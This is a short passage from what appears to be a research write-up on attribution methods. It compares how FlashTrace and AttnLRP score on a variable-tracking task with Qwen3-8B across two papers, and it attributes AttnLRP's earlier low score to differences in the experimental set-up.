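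The ranking of two methods can reverse between versions of the same task. Using the top tenth of the tokens in the simplest variable-tracking task on Qwen3-8B, Pan and colleagues found 70% of the evidence with FlashTrace and 21% with AttnLRP. *DeltaTrace*, using the same fraction, reports 72% for FlashTrace and 83% for AttnLRP. In its version, the methods explain only the answer tokens and rank only the passage tokens, and FlashTrace takes three steps back through the reasoning instead of one. Neither paper tests these differences separately, but FlashTrace's score barely changed while AttnLRP's roughly quadrupled, so AttnLRP's low score in the original comparison may have been due more to the set-up than to its propagation rules.
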